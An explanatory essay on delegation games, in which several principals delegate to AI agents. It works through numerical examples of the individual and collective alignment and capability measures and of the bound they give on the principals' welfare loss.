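# Splitting collective welfare loss into control failures and cooperation failures when several principals delegate to AI agents

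## Principals, agents and the two ways a group can lose

A delegation game models what happens when several people or organisations, the *principals*, each hand their decisions to an *agent*, and the agents then deal with one another. An agent can be an employee, a bidding program or a self-driving car. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) sets out the model to separate two ways in which the principals can end up worse off than they need be. In a control failure, an agent fails its own principal by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right one badly. In a cooperation failure, the agents work badly together, which can happen even when each serves its principal faithfully.

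Agents with different owners already meet in practice. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classifieds market that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, ran among 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and a separate Claude agent then haggled for each of them without human intervention. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. This was a pilot with volunteers from a single company, and most businesses have not gone nearly as far. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, draws on consultations with firms in several industries and reports that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected even their own agents to one another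 on purpose.

### A game in table form

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the *strategies* available to each, and each player's *utility*, a number assigned to every possible outcome. A table can fully describe a game with two players. Suppose that Ada and Bo, who run small firms, want to talk on the phone. Each proposes a morning or afternoon slot without knowing the other's choice, and the call takes place only if the slots match. In each cell, Ada's utility comes first.

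| | Bo: morning | Bo: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada: morning** | 24, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada: afternoon** | 0, 0 | 8, 12 |

Both want the call, but Ada would much rather have it in the morning and Bo in the afternoon. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility they can get, given the others' strategies. If Bo proposes the afternoon, Ada's best response is to propose it too, since she gets 8 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. Two easily spotted equilibria are for both to propose the morning and for both to propose the afternoon.

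The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities over the plain, or *pure*, strategies. Suppose Ada proposes the morning with probability 2/3. Bo then expects 6 × 2/3 = 4 from the morning and 12 × 1/3 = 4 from the afternoon, so any choice, including a random one, is a best response. If Bo proposes the morning with probability 1/4, Ada expects 24 × 1/4 = 6 from the morning and 8 × 3/4 = 6 from the afternoon, so she has no reason to change either. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, but a stable result can still be bad for everybody. Here the slots clash with probability 7/12, and Ada and Bo expect utilities of only 6 and 4, less than each would get if they settled on either slot.

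### Scale, shift and the choice of weights

The utilities in the table have no units and encode a player's preferences, including preferences between gambles. For Ada, a guaranteed afternoon call (8) is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a morning call (24) and otherwise no call (0). Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 85, 245 and 5. The gamble is now worth (245 + 5 + 5)/3 = 85, so Ada is still indifferent, and her other preferences don't change either. Sourbut and colleagues build on the general result, standard in economics, that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant (a *positive affine transformation*).

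This freedom is harmless for one player, but it matters when we add players' utilities together. If *social welfare* is the average of the players' utilities, a morning call scores (24 + 6)/2 = 15 and an afternoon call scores (8 + 12)/2 = 10, so the morning is better for the pair. Multiplying Bo's utilities by 4 changes neither Bo's preferences nor the three equilibria, but the averages become 24 and 28, so the afternoon is now better.

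Anyone who adds up utilities therefore chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how much each player's stakes count, and the game itself does not determine that choice. Sourbut and colleagues use the plain average and remark that their concepts do not depend heavily on it. That seems true of the definitions, but which outcome counts as best for the group does depend on it.

### Two tables and a number line

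Now suppose Ada and Bo each leave the booking to a software assistant. This is a delegation game, which has one set of strategies and two payoff tables over the same outcomes. The principals' table is the one above. The agents' table describes which outcomes the assistants actually steer towards, and how strongly, which may differ from what the principals want. In symbols, the game is a triple *D* = (*S*, *u*, *û*), where *S* is the set of possible strategy combinations, *u* gives the agents' utilities and *û* gives the principals'. Assigning utilities to an agent doesn't imply that it has feelings.

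Sourbut and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. Principals and agents are paired one to one, and only the agents act, so Ada and Bo cannot correct a booking or call each other. Anthropic's market came close to meeting both assumptions. Many arrangements do not meet both, such as a platform whose single program serves thousands of customers, or a car whose passenger can grab the wheel. Sourbut and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

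Suppose that Ada's assistant still runs on the settings of a previous user, who liked to keep mornings free. In the agents' table Ada's two numbers have then changed places:

| | Bo's assistant: morning | Bo's assistant: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's assistant: morning** | 8, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada's assistant: afternoon** | 0, 0 | 24, 12 |

The assistants book the afternoon, which is the best slot for both of them in their own table. Judging how well Ada and Bo have done requires comparing the result in the principals' table with several benchmarks, each an average over the two principals.

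```
0              5              10             15       18
|--------------|--------------|--------------|--------|
lowest         worst          actual         maximal  ideal
               equilibrium
```

*Ideal welfare* is the welfare the pair would have if both got their favourite outcome at once, which here is (24 + 12)/2 = 18. No booking can achieve this, because the call cannot be in both the morning and the afternoon. *Maximal welfare* is the highest welfare that any available outcome gives, here 15. The gap of 3 comes from the conflict between Ada and Bo, and better assistants would not close it. The afternoon call gives an actual welfare of 10. *Welfare regret* is maximal welfare minus actual welfare, here 15 − 10 = 5.

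The mark at 5 is the random equilibrium worked out earlier, where the expected utilities were 6 and 4. It is the lowest welfare Ada and Bo could get at an equilibrium of their own table. Dividing maximal welfare by it gives the *price of anarchy*, 15/5 = 3, which means that players who each look after only their own payoff may end up at equilibrium with a third of the welfare available. Sourbut and colleagues credit the idea to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) and describe it as a difference in welfare, but it is usually defined as a ratio. Adding 10 to every utility in the table leaves the difference at 10 but lowers the ratio from 3 to 25/15, or about 1.7. The ratio is therefore meaningful only for quantities with a meaningful zero, such as travel times or money.

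In the story so far, Ada's assistant is to blame for the lost 5. The two assistants cooperated flawlessly, reaching an average of 18 in their own table, the highest it allows. The fault lies between Ada and her assistant, so this is a control failure.

If Ada's assistant is loyal instead, the agents' table is identical to the principals'. The assistants may still settle on the afternoon, since it is one of the equilibria, which again leaves Ada and Bo at 10. This time the assistants also fall 5 short by their own table, so the failure is one of cooperation. (It counts as a failure only on the weights chosen above. Bo prefers the afternoon, and it would be the right result if Bo's stakes counted four times over. A clash of slots would be a loss on any positive weights.) In the first case Ada should change the settings, while in the second the assistants need a way to agree on a slot. The calendar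 entry is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the entry cannot tell which remedy is needed.

The two failures can also cancel each other out. Under the old settings, both morning is still an equilibrium for the assistants, though a bad one by their own table, with an average of 7. If the assistants settled on it, Ada and Bo would get the full 15. So measuring how badly the agents fail can at best give an upper bound on the principals' loss.

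### Where the distinction comes from

Economists have long studied control failures as the *principal-agent problem*. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) describe an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and who knows something the principal does not. The principal may not know what the agent does once hired (hidden action, or moral hazard) or what the agent was like beforehand (hidden information, or adverse selection). The resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what they got is the *agency loss*.

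In their worked example, a mine owner cannot see whether an employee works hard. The mine yields $2,000 if things go well and $500 otherwise, and hard work raises the chance of the good result from one third to two thirds. An employee on a flat wage gains nothing from working hard and so shirks, which leaves the owner with an expected $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only when the mine yields $2,000, makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

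A cooperation failure cannot happen in the mine, because there is only one interest to serve. The same is true when one principal has many agents. Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to a supervising AI program that hands out subtasks to several others, and a single principal's goals still define success however many subordinates the program has. Cooperation failures become possible once there is a second principal. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In their terms, work on aligning a machine with its user deals with "vertical" coordination, where one party clearly has priority. Cooperative AI, the field they were proposing, is mainly about "horizontal" coordination, where several principals have preferences that all deserve weight. It takes the parties' preferences as given and studies how they can do better jointly, through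 bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. They argued that research on vertical coordination had relatively neglected these problems.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) gave reasons to think that the horizontal problem would arise soon after the vertical one was solved, leaving little time to work on it in between. They sorted delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, from single/single to multi/multi, and argued that single/single delegation to a powerful system tends not to last. Outsiders will want a share in controlling the system, and its makers may disagree over its use. The makers can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups have a strong incentive to build their own. Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, but their argument rests on incentives and also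 applies when the stakes are far smaller. They left open whether people would manage the resulting systems by ordinary means, as governments did with ozone-depleting chemicals, or be caught unprepared, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, to which competing firms' trading algorithms contributed.

These works use the word "control" differently. For Critch and Krueger, it means the human ability to keep or regain command of a situation when normal instruction fails, for instance by shutting a system down. Sourbut and colleagues use it for the whole vertical relation between principal and agent, so they also count it as a control problem when an obedient assistant books the wrong slot through incompetence. Their delegation game models both control and cooperation in a multi/multi case where principals and agents are paired. They divide each relation according to whether the parties'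 preferences agree and whether the agents are competent to act on them. This gives four measures, which they use to set an upper bound on the principals' welfare regret.

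## Two self-driving cars: the four measures defined and computed

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate their measures with a game between two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. The cars are the agents and the passengers are the principals. Each car takes either the autobahn (A) or a beachfront road (B). A car gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road, but if both cars take the same road, each car's payoff falls by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. The passengers' payoffs follow no such rule. In the table, AB means that car 1 takes the autobahn and car 2 takes the beachfront road.

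| Outcome | Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' average | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| AB | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BA | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each car gets more from the autobahn whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there too, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. So AA is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives the passengers an average of 2.5, which is half of what they would get from BA, the favourite outcome of both. (The appendix that works through this example adds the two players' payoffs where the paper's own definition averages them, so its welfare figures are twice those given here.)

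Control and cooperation can each fail through alignment or through capability, and the cars could run into all four problems:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Car 1 takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the beachfront | Car 2 takes the beachfront because it miscalculates the best route |
| **Cooperation** | Each car does best alone on the autobahn, and they can't both have that | The cars cause congestion because they can't plan or communicate well enough |

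### Five requirements

Before defining anything, Sourbut and colleagues list five properties that they think any measures of these problems should have.

1. The four measures are independent, so every combination of values can occur. A loyal agent may be incompetent, for example, and agents with conflicting goals may be good at striking deals.
2. Individual alignment (IA) is 1 exactly when agent and principal have identical preferences, and 0 exactly when their preferences are opposite. Collective alignment (CA) is 1 exactly when all the players have identical preferences.
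3. Agents with full individual and collective capability reach their own maximal welfare. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals reach theirs.
4. If CA is 1, maximal welfare equals ideal welfare.
5. Rewriting the utilities without changing anyone's preferences leaves the individual measures unchanged. The collective measures stay the same as long as the group's ranking of outcomes, by social welfare, stays the same too.

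The measures are defined so that alignment depends only on the payoff tables and capability only on how the agents play. The two are therefore independent, in that either can in principle vary without changing the other.

The third requirement is too strong as stated. Perfect scores on alignment and capability guarantee the principals only a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning one where no principal can gain unless another loses. Suppose that in the phone call between Ada and Bo, both assistants are loyal, but the table for Bo's assistant lists all of Bo's utilities at four times their size. IA is still 1 for both, yet assistants that cooperate perfectly will now book the afternoon, which is the worse slot for Ada and Bo as a pair. To rule this out, Sourbut and colleagues add a condition called *calibration*, which requires the agents' joint welfare to weight the players in the same proportions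 as the principals' joint welfare does.

### Putting preferences on a common scale

Because stretching or shifting a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged, Sourbut and colleagues *normalise* each function before comparing a car with its passenger. They subtract a centre, *c*, and then divide by a size, *m*:

ν(*u*) = (*u* − *c*(*u*)) / *m*(*u* − *c*(*u*))

The centre has to scale and shift with the utilities, so if every utility doubles and then rises by 5, the centre must do the same. The size has to be a *norm*, which is a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers, such as the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length or the largest absolute value in the list. Under these conditions two utility functions have the same normalised form exactly when they express the same preferences. If a player is indifferent between all outcomes, the size is zero and the formula would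 divide by zero, so Sourbut and colleagues set the normalised function to zero everywhere.

For the two cars, the centre is the point halfway between the highest and lowest payoff, and the size is the largest distance from that centre (the *maximum norm*). Passenger 1's payoffs run from 2 to 4, so the centre is 3 and the size is 1. For passenger 2 and both cars, the payoffs run from 0 to 6, so the centre is also 3 but the size is 3. The appendix gives the formula for the centre as (max − min)/2, which must be a slip for (max + min)/2. The printed formula would put passenger 1's centre at 1, but the calculation that follows uses 3. The printed formula's result also would not change if all the payoffs rose by the same amount.

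| Outcome | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Gap | Car 2 | Passenger 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| BA | −1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### Individual alignment

Individual alignment is a matter of how far apart the two normalised functions lie, measured with the same norm:

IA = 1 − ½ *m*(ν(*û*) − ν(*u*))

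Here *û* is the principal's utility function and *u* is the agent's. Two functions of size 1 can be at most 2 apart, so halving the distance keeps IA between 0 and 1.

With the maximum norm, the distance is the largest gap in the table. For car 1 this is 4/3, at BA, so IA = 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. For car 2 it is 1/3, at AB, so IA = 1 − ½ × 1/3 = 5/6. Car 1 ranks its passenger's favourite outcome third out of four, while car 2 differs from its passenger only in rating its own trip along the beachfront a little lower.

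By this measure, car 1, with a score of 1/3, matches its passenger less well than a car with no preferences would. A car that was indifferent between all outcomes would have a normalised function of zero, at distance 1 from that of any passenger who does have preferences, and would score 1/2.

Car 1's score depends on the outcome BA, which never happens when both cars follow their incentives. BA still counts, although one could argue that only disagreements about outcomes that might occur are worth measuring. Sourbut and colleagues considered weighting outcomes by whether they are equilibria and decided against it. Which outcomes are stable depends on how capable the agents are, so this weighting would make alignment depend on capability, and the measures would no longer be independent.

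They also discuss weighting each outcome by how often it occurs in actual play. With a suitably weighted Euclidean norm, the distance then becomes √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two players' payoffs. The link to a familiar statistic is attractive, but this weighting requires knowing how the agents will play, and it ignores disagreements about outcomes that never occur. They settle on giving every outcome some weight, arguing that what happens in a game does not change how far the players' preferences agree. This seems right for the cars. Passenger 1 has reason to complain about a car that rates BA so low, and part of the complaint is that BA never comes about.

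### Collective alignment

Game theorists usually treat zero-sum games as the extreme of conflict and games in which all players get the same payoff as the extreme of harmony. The AI Alignment Forum post *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2* asks how to quantify alignment in the games in between, and what information this requires besides the payoff table. Collective alignment is one possible answer. It requires a choice of centre and norm, and a decision to treat the size of each player's utilities as meaningful.

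Sourbut and colleagues compare each player with an imaginary player who cares only about the group. To build this player's utility function, μ, they average the normalised utilities, giving each player a weight λ equal to that player's share of the total size:

λᵢ = *m*ᵢ / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)

μ = λ₁ν(*u*₁) + … + λₙν(*u*ₙ)

CA = 1 − [λ₁*m*(μ − ν(*u*₁)) + … + λₙ*m*(μ − ν(*u*ₙ))]

The function μ ranks outcomes exactly as social welfare does. Sourbut and colleagues use it in place of a fully normalised welfare function because it leads to tighter bounds later. In a game of pure conflict the players' utilities cancel out, so μ is zero, every player is at distance 1 from it, and CA is 0. The weights λ appear again in the formula for CA because a player's disagreement with the group matters more when that player's preferences are strong.

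Both cars have size 3, so each has a weight of 1/2. μ is therefore the plain average of their normalised payoffs, which is 0 at AA, 1/3 at AB and BA, and −1 at BB. Each car's largest gap from μ is 2/3, so CA = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The cars agree that BB is the worst outcome but have opposite preferences between AB and BA. Their ideal welfare is 6, and their maximal welfare is 4.

The same calculation for the passengers uses sizes of 1 and 3, and so weights of 1/4 and 3/4.

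| Outcome | μ for the passengers | Gap from passenger 1 | Gap from passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | −3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The largest gaps are 3/4 and 1/4, so CA = 1 − (1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4) = 5/8. The passengers' preferences are closer to each other than the cars' preferences are, so some of the conflict comes from the cars.

The score of 5/8 also shows that the converse of the fourth requirement is false. Both passengers like BA best, so their maximal and ideal welfare are equal, at 5, although their CA is well below 1. They disagree about how bad the other outcomes are. Passenger 1 thinks AA is the worst outcome, and passenger 2 thinks BB is.

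With only two players, the formula for CA reduces to

CA = 1 − 2λ₁λ₂ *m*(ν(*u*₁) − ν(*u*₂))

If the two sizes are equal, 2λ₁λ₂ is 1/2 and this is the formula for IA, applied to two players instead of an agent and a principal. Unequal sizes raise CA. Two people with exactly opposite preferences have a CA of 0 if their sizes are equal, but 1/4 if one size is three times the other, because the group's welfare then mostly follows the person with more at stake. The second requirement allows this because it specifies only what a CA of 1 means.

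CA, unlike IA, therefore depends on how much weight each player's stakes get. If passenger 1's payoffs were three times as large, with the same preferences, the passengers' CA would fall from 5/8 to 1/2. The fifth requirement also permits this, because tripling one player's payoffs changes how the group ranks gambles even when the best outcome stays the same.

Calibration also compares sizes. For each pair, Sourbut and colleagues divide the principal's size by the agent's. The ratio is 1/3 for passenger 1 and car 1, and 3/3 = 1 for passenger 2 and car 2 (the appendix mistakenly swaps the two). Perfect calibration would require equal ratios. The cars' joint welfare weighs both cars equally, while the passengers' joint welfare gives passenger 2 three times the weight of passenger 1, so, as Sourbut and colleagues note, even fully aligned cars would not necessarily choose what is best for the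 passengers. In this game they would, because BA is both passengers' favourite and therefore has the highest joint welfare under any positive weights. That guarantee does not hold for Bo and Ada, who want different slots.

An artificial agent's choices reveal its preferences but not how large its utilities are compared with another agent's, so it's not obvious where that size would come from. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that the weights may be implicit in how agents trade off one party's gains against another's, for example because of their principals' instructions or the rates at which they exchange goods.

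### Why the choice of norm matters

The definitions require a *strictly convex* norm, meaning that if two different lists both have size 1, the list halfway between them has a size below 1. Euclidean length has this property, but the maximum norm does not.

The property is there to ensure the second requirement, that IA is 0 only for opposite preferences. Suppose a principal values three outcomes at (−1, 0, 1). The opposite preferences are (1, 0, −1), and under the maximum norm the distance between the two is 2, the largest possible. But an agent with utilities (1, 1, −1) is also at distance 2, because the maximum norm depends only on the largest gap, so it also gets an IA of 0. This agent's preferences are not opposite to the principal's, because it is indifferent between the first two outcomes, while an agent with opposite preferences would strictly prefer the first. With mean-centred utilities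 and Euclidean length, the indifferent agent gets an IA of about 0.03, which is low but not zero.

Normalising with one norm and measuring distance with another is worse, because an agent that partly agrees with the principal can then count as more misaligned than one that disagrees about everything. For example, if we scale by the largest value and then measure Euclidean distance, the truly opposite agent is about 2.83 away from the principal and the agent with (1, 1, −1) is 3 away. Both steps must therefore use the same norm.

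Sourbut and colleagues say they use the maximum norm for the cars because it gives cleaner numbers. Their upper bounds on the principals' loss still hold under this norm, and a score of 1 still means identical preferences. The guarantee about a score of 0 no longer holds, but neither car scores near 0.

In their simulations they use the mean payoff as the centre and Euclidean length as the size. Applied to the cars, that choice gives somewhat different values:

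| Measure | Midpoint and maximum norm | Mean and Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| IA, car 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| IA, car 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| CA, cars | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CA, passengers | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The order of the scores hardly changes, but the shift from 0.33 to 0.24 for car 1 is not trivial. An IA figure means little without knowing which norm produced it, and comparing figures from different norms would be a mistake.

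### Individual capability

Capability depends on what the cars actually do, so the payoff tables alone do not determine it. Sourbut and colleagues considered several ways to measure it for a single agent. The number of strategies open to the agent is a poor measure, because having fewer options can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver who visibly cannot swerve forces the other to give way. Computing time and memory are another possible measure, but they preferred one that doesn't depend on such details. They follow Legg and Hutter's work on machine intelligence and treat capability as an agent's success in achieving its goals, whatever they are, across many situations.

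In a game, the situation an agent faces is what the other agents do. Individual capability (IC) holds the others' strategies fixed and places the agent's result between the worst and the best it could have got:

IC = (utility reached − lowest available) / (highest available − lowest available)

An agent that plays a best response scores 1, and one that picks the worst possible reply scores 0. The shortfall, 1 − IC, is the agent's ε, and Sourbut and colleagues call it an *ε-Nash equilibrium* when every agent stays within its own ε of a best response. The formula treats all causes of the shortfall alike, whether the agent miscalculates, occasionally acts at random, or stops searching once a result is good enough.

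In this example, each car's IC is the probability that it takes the autobahn, so a car that does so nine times out of ten has an IC of 0.9. Suppose car 2 is on the autobahn. Car 1 gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beachfront, so if it takes the autobahn with probability *p*, it expects 2 + *p*, and its IC is (2 + *p* − 2)/(3 − 2) = *p*. If car 2 is on the beachfront, car 1 expects 6*p* out of a possible 6, so its IC is again *p*.

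IC measures how close an agent comes to its best reply as a fraction, so it doesn't reflect the size of the stakes. In this example, car 1 loses 1 from a wrong turn when car 2 is on the autobahn and 6 when car 2 is on the beachfront, yet the same error rate gives the same IC in both cases.

A high IC is not always good for the group either. Two cars with an IC of 1 both take the autobahn and get 3 each. If one of them takes the beachfront by mistake, there is less congestion and the average rises to 4.

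### Collective capability

Sourbut and colleagues give collective capability its own measure so that they can separate how far the agents' interests conflict from how well the agents overcome the conflict. They reject the alternative, which is to treat everything about the agents' ability to cooperate as part of the game, because it mixes these two questions. Under that approach, if the cars can talk by radio, one can say that they are playing a different game, in which a strategy includes what to do after each possible message.

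Instead they start from the idea behind the price of anarchy and compare maximal welfare with the worst Nash equilibrium. They use the worst equilibrium so that the measure also picks up failures to settle on a good one, which can happen even to players with identical preferences. Collective capability (CC) is the share of that gap which the agents are sure to recover:

welfare the agents are sure of = *w*(ε) + CC × (*w*max − *w*(0))

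Here *w*max is the agents' maximal welfare, *w*(0) is their welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *w*(ε) is their welfare in the worst ε-Nash equilibrium, given each agent's individual shortfall. The formula starts from *w*(ε) because agents that make mistakes may end up worse off than in any Nash equilibrium. *w*(ε) can never exceed *w*(0), since every Nash equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium. If mistakes make *w*(ε) lower than *w*(0), even a CC of 1 will not guarantee maximal welfare, and the agents will get only as close to it as their individual capabilities allow.

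CC measures the result the agents reach, regardless of how they cooperate. They may make binding commitments, exchange messages, follow a convention or rely on an institution such as a traffic authority.

For cars that make no mistakes, *w*(ε) and *w*(0) are both 3, the average at AA, and *w*max is 4. A CC of 0 means the cars may do no better than if both took the autobahn, and a CC of 1 means they always take different routes.

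### What partial cooperation costs the passengers

Sourbut and colleagues then take a case in which car 1 has an IC of 0.9 (so its ε is 0.1), car 2 has an IC of 0.7 (so its ε is 0.3) and the pair has a CC of 0.5. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the cars take the autobahn, their average welfare is 4*p*₁ + 4*p*₂ − 5*p*₁*p*₂. With *p*₁ between 0.9 and 1 and *p*₂ between 0.7 and 1, this is lowest when both are 1. So *w*(ε) is 3, the same as *w*(0), because any mistakes these cars make would only reduce traffic on the autobahn. (The same holds whenever at least one car's ε is 1/5 or less.) The agents are guaranteed an average welfare of at least 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 3.5, so their own regret is at most 0.5.

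Many different ways of driving satisfy this, and the passengers are not indifferent between them:

| Car 1 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Cars' average | Passengers' average | Passengers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | half the time | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| half the time | always | 3.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| never | 7 times in 8 | 3.5 | 4.56 | 0.44 |
| never | always | 4 | 5 | 0 |

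With a CC of 0.5, the passengers' average regret lies between 0 and 2.25. The appendix gives a range of sums equivalent to averages of about 0.44 to 2.25, which is correct only if the cars average exactly 3.5. A CC of 0.5 means they average *at least* 3.5, so BA, which gives them 4, also qualifies and lowers the minimum regret to 0. The appendix has another misprint in its formula for the strategies that give exactly 3.5, which should read *p*₂ = (8*p*₁ − 7)/(10*p*₁ − 8). The IC figures can only describe how each car would act on its own, since cars that took the autobahn with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 would average 3.25, less than the 3.5 that the CC requires.

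At the top of this wide range, the passengers lose 2.25 out of a possible 5, nearly as much as the 2.5 they lose when the cars do not cooperate at all. The first two rows of the table show why. They are mirror images from the cars' point of view, with one car always on the autobahn and the other giving way half the time. But it matters a great deal to the passengers which car gives way, because passenger 1 likes the beachfront and passenger 2 doesn't.

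Better cooperation alone would not remove this uncertainty. With a CC of 1 and no individual mistakes, the cars would average 4, but they could do so at either AB or BA, and their payoffs give no reason to prefer either. The passengers lose 2 at AB and nothing at BA. Correcting car 1's preferences would help more. If car 1 had the same payoffs as its passenger, car 2 would still take the autobahn, car 1's best response would be the beachfront, and BA would be the only equilibrium. The passengers would then get their full 5 even with a CC of 0, provided the cars made no individual mistakes.

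## How far the four measures bound the principals' loss

Anyone with both payoff tables can calculate the passengers' loss directly. Sourbut and colleagues seek a bound on that loss that requires only the four measures, the sizes of the utilities and a few welfare levels. Their proof replaces the principals' utilities with the agents' utilities, then replaces the agents' separate gains with their joint welfare, and bounds the error each replacement can introduce.

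### From the principals' utilities to the agents'

Let *b* be the outcome that is best for the principals as a group, and *s* the outcome that the agents reach. A hat marks whatever belongs to a principal, so *m̂*ᵢ is the size of principal *i*'s utilities and *ŵ* is the principals' welfare. A utility equals its normalised form times its size, plus its centre, and the centres cancel when we subtract one outcome from another. With *n* pairs, and Σ for a sum over them, the principals' regret is

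*ŵ*(*b*) − *ŵ*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ [ν(*û*ᵢ)(*b*) − ν(*û*ᵢ)(*s*)]

Now put each agent's normalised utility in place of its principal's. By the definition of IA, the two functions lie at a distance of 2(1 − IAᵢ). That distance takes in every outcome, while the regret involves only *b* and *s*, so the proof needs a constant *K* such that the gap at any single outcome is at most *K* times the distance. For both the maximum norm and Euclidean length, *K* = 1 will do. In the worst case an agent undervalues *b* and overvalues *s*, each by the largest possible gap. The error for a pair is then 4*K*(1 − IAᵢ), times the principal's size. The result is Proposition 6:

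regret ≤ (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*b*) − *u*ᵢ(*s*)] + (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ = *m̂*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ is the ratio of sizes discussed under calibration. It converts the agent's units into the principal's. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten divides its *r* by ten, so the product stays the same. The inequality holds for any outcome, equilibrium or not, and holds on average when the agents randomise.

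### From separate gains to joint welfare

The first sum in Proposition 6 adds up what each agent would gain from a move to *b*, at a separate exchange rate for each pair. Collective capability, however, concerns the agents' joint welfare, in which every agent's units count equally. So the next step applies one common rate *q*, which can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest *r*ᵢ, and collects the differences in a remainder:

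*R*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*m̂*ᵢ − *q* *m*ᵢ) [ν(*u*ᵢ)(*b*) − ν(*u*ᵢ)(*s*)]

The first sum then equals *q*[*w*(*b*) − *w*(*s*)] + *R*(*s*). Since the agents' welfare at *b* cannot exceed their maximal welfare, the bracket is at most the agents' own regret. The definition of CC limits that regret in turn, and Theorem 1 follows:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *q*[(*w*(0) − *w*(ε)) + (1 − CC)(*w*max − *w*(0))] + *R*(*s*)

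The first term covers misalignment between agents and principals. The terms in square brackets cover the agents' individual mistakes, through *w*(0) − *w*(ε), and their failure to cooperate, through 1 − CC. Collective alignment has no term of its own, but it affects how large *R* can be.

### The bound for the two cars

At the equilibrium AA, neither car makes mistakes and the cars do not cooperate at all. The passengers' best outcome is BA. With the midpoint and the maximum norm, the passengers' sizes are 1 and 3, both cars have size 3, and *K* is 1. A convenient common rate is the passengers' total size divided by the cars' total size, so *q* = 4/6 = 2/3.

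- Misalignment: (4/2) × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) = 7/3
- Cooperation: 2/3 × (4 − 3) = 2/3
- Remainder: ½ × [(1 − 2)(−1/3 − 0) + (3 − 2)(1 − 0)] = 2/3

The sum is 11/3, or about 3.67. The passengers lose 2.5, so the bound holds. But it excludes no possible loss, because they could never lose more than 3.5, the difference between BA and the worst outcome, BB.

All of the excess comes from the misalignment term. Between AA and BA, passenger 1's normalised utility rises by 2 while car 1's falls by 1/3, a discrepancy of 7/3, compared with the 8/3 that the proof allows for. Car 2 and its passenger agree exactly about AA and BA. They differ only over AB, which is neither what happened nor what should have happened. But IA is a single number and does not show which outcomes a disagreement concerns, so the proof has to assume that it concerns AA and BA. For car 2, this assumption adds 1 to the excess,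 and car 1 adds the remaining 1/6.

The result still fails with a different norm. With the mean as the centre and Euclidean length as the size, the bound at AA is about 4.32 for *K* = 1 and about 3.91 for the smallest *K* that works for four outcomes.

The same calculation for other cases shows where the bound responds to improvement. The cooperation column uses the cars' actual regret.

| Case | Misalignment | Cooperation | Remainder | Bound | Actual regret |
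|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars on the autobahn (AA) | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.5 |
| Full cooperation, at AB | 2.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 2 |
| Full cooperation, at BA | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Car 1 given its passenger's payoffs (BA) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the cars learn to cooperate and settle on AB, the bound does not change, because the remainder grows by exactly as much as the cooperation term shrinks. Giving car 1 its passenger's payoffs lowers the bound to 1. The misalignment term drops to 1, the exchange rates become equal, and the only equilibrium is also the cars' best outcome. The true loss is then 0, but a bound of 1 is still useful when the loss could be as high as 3.5.

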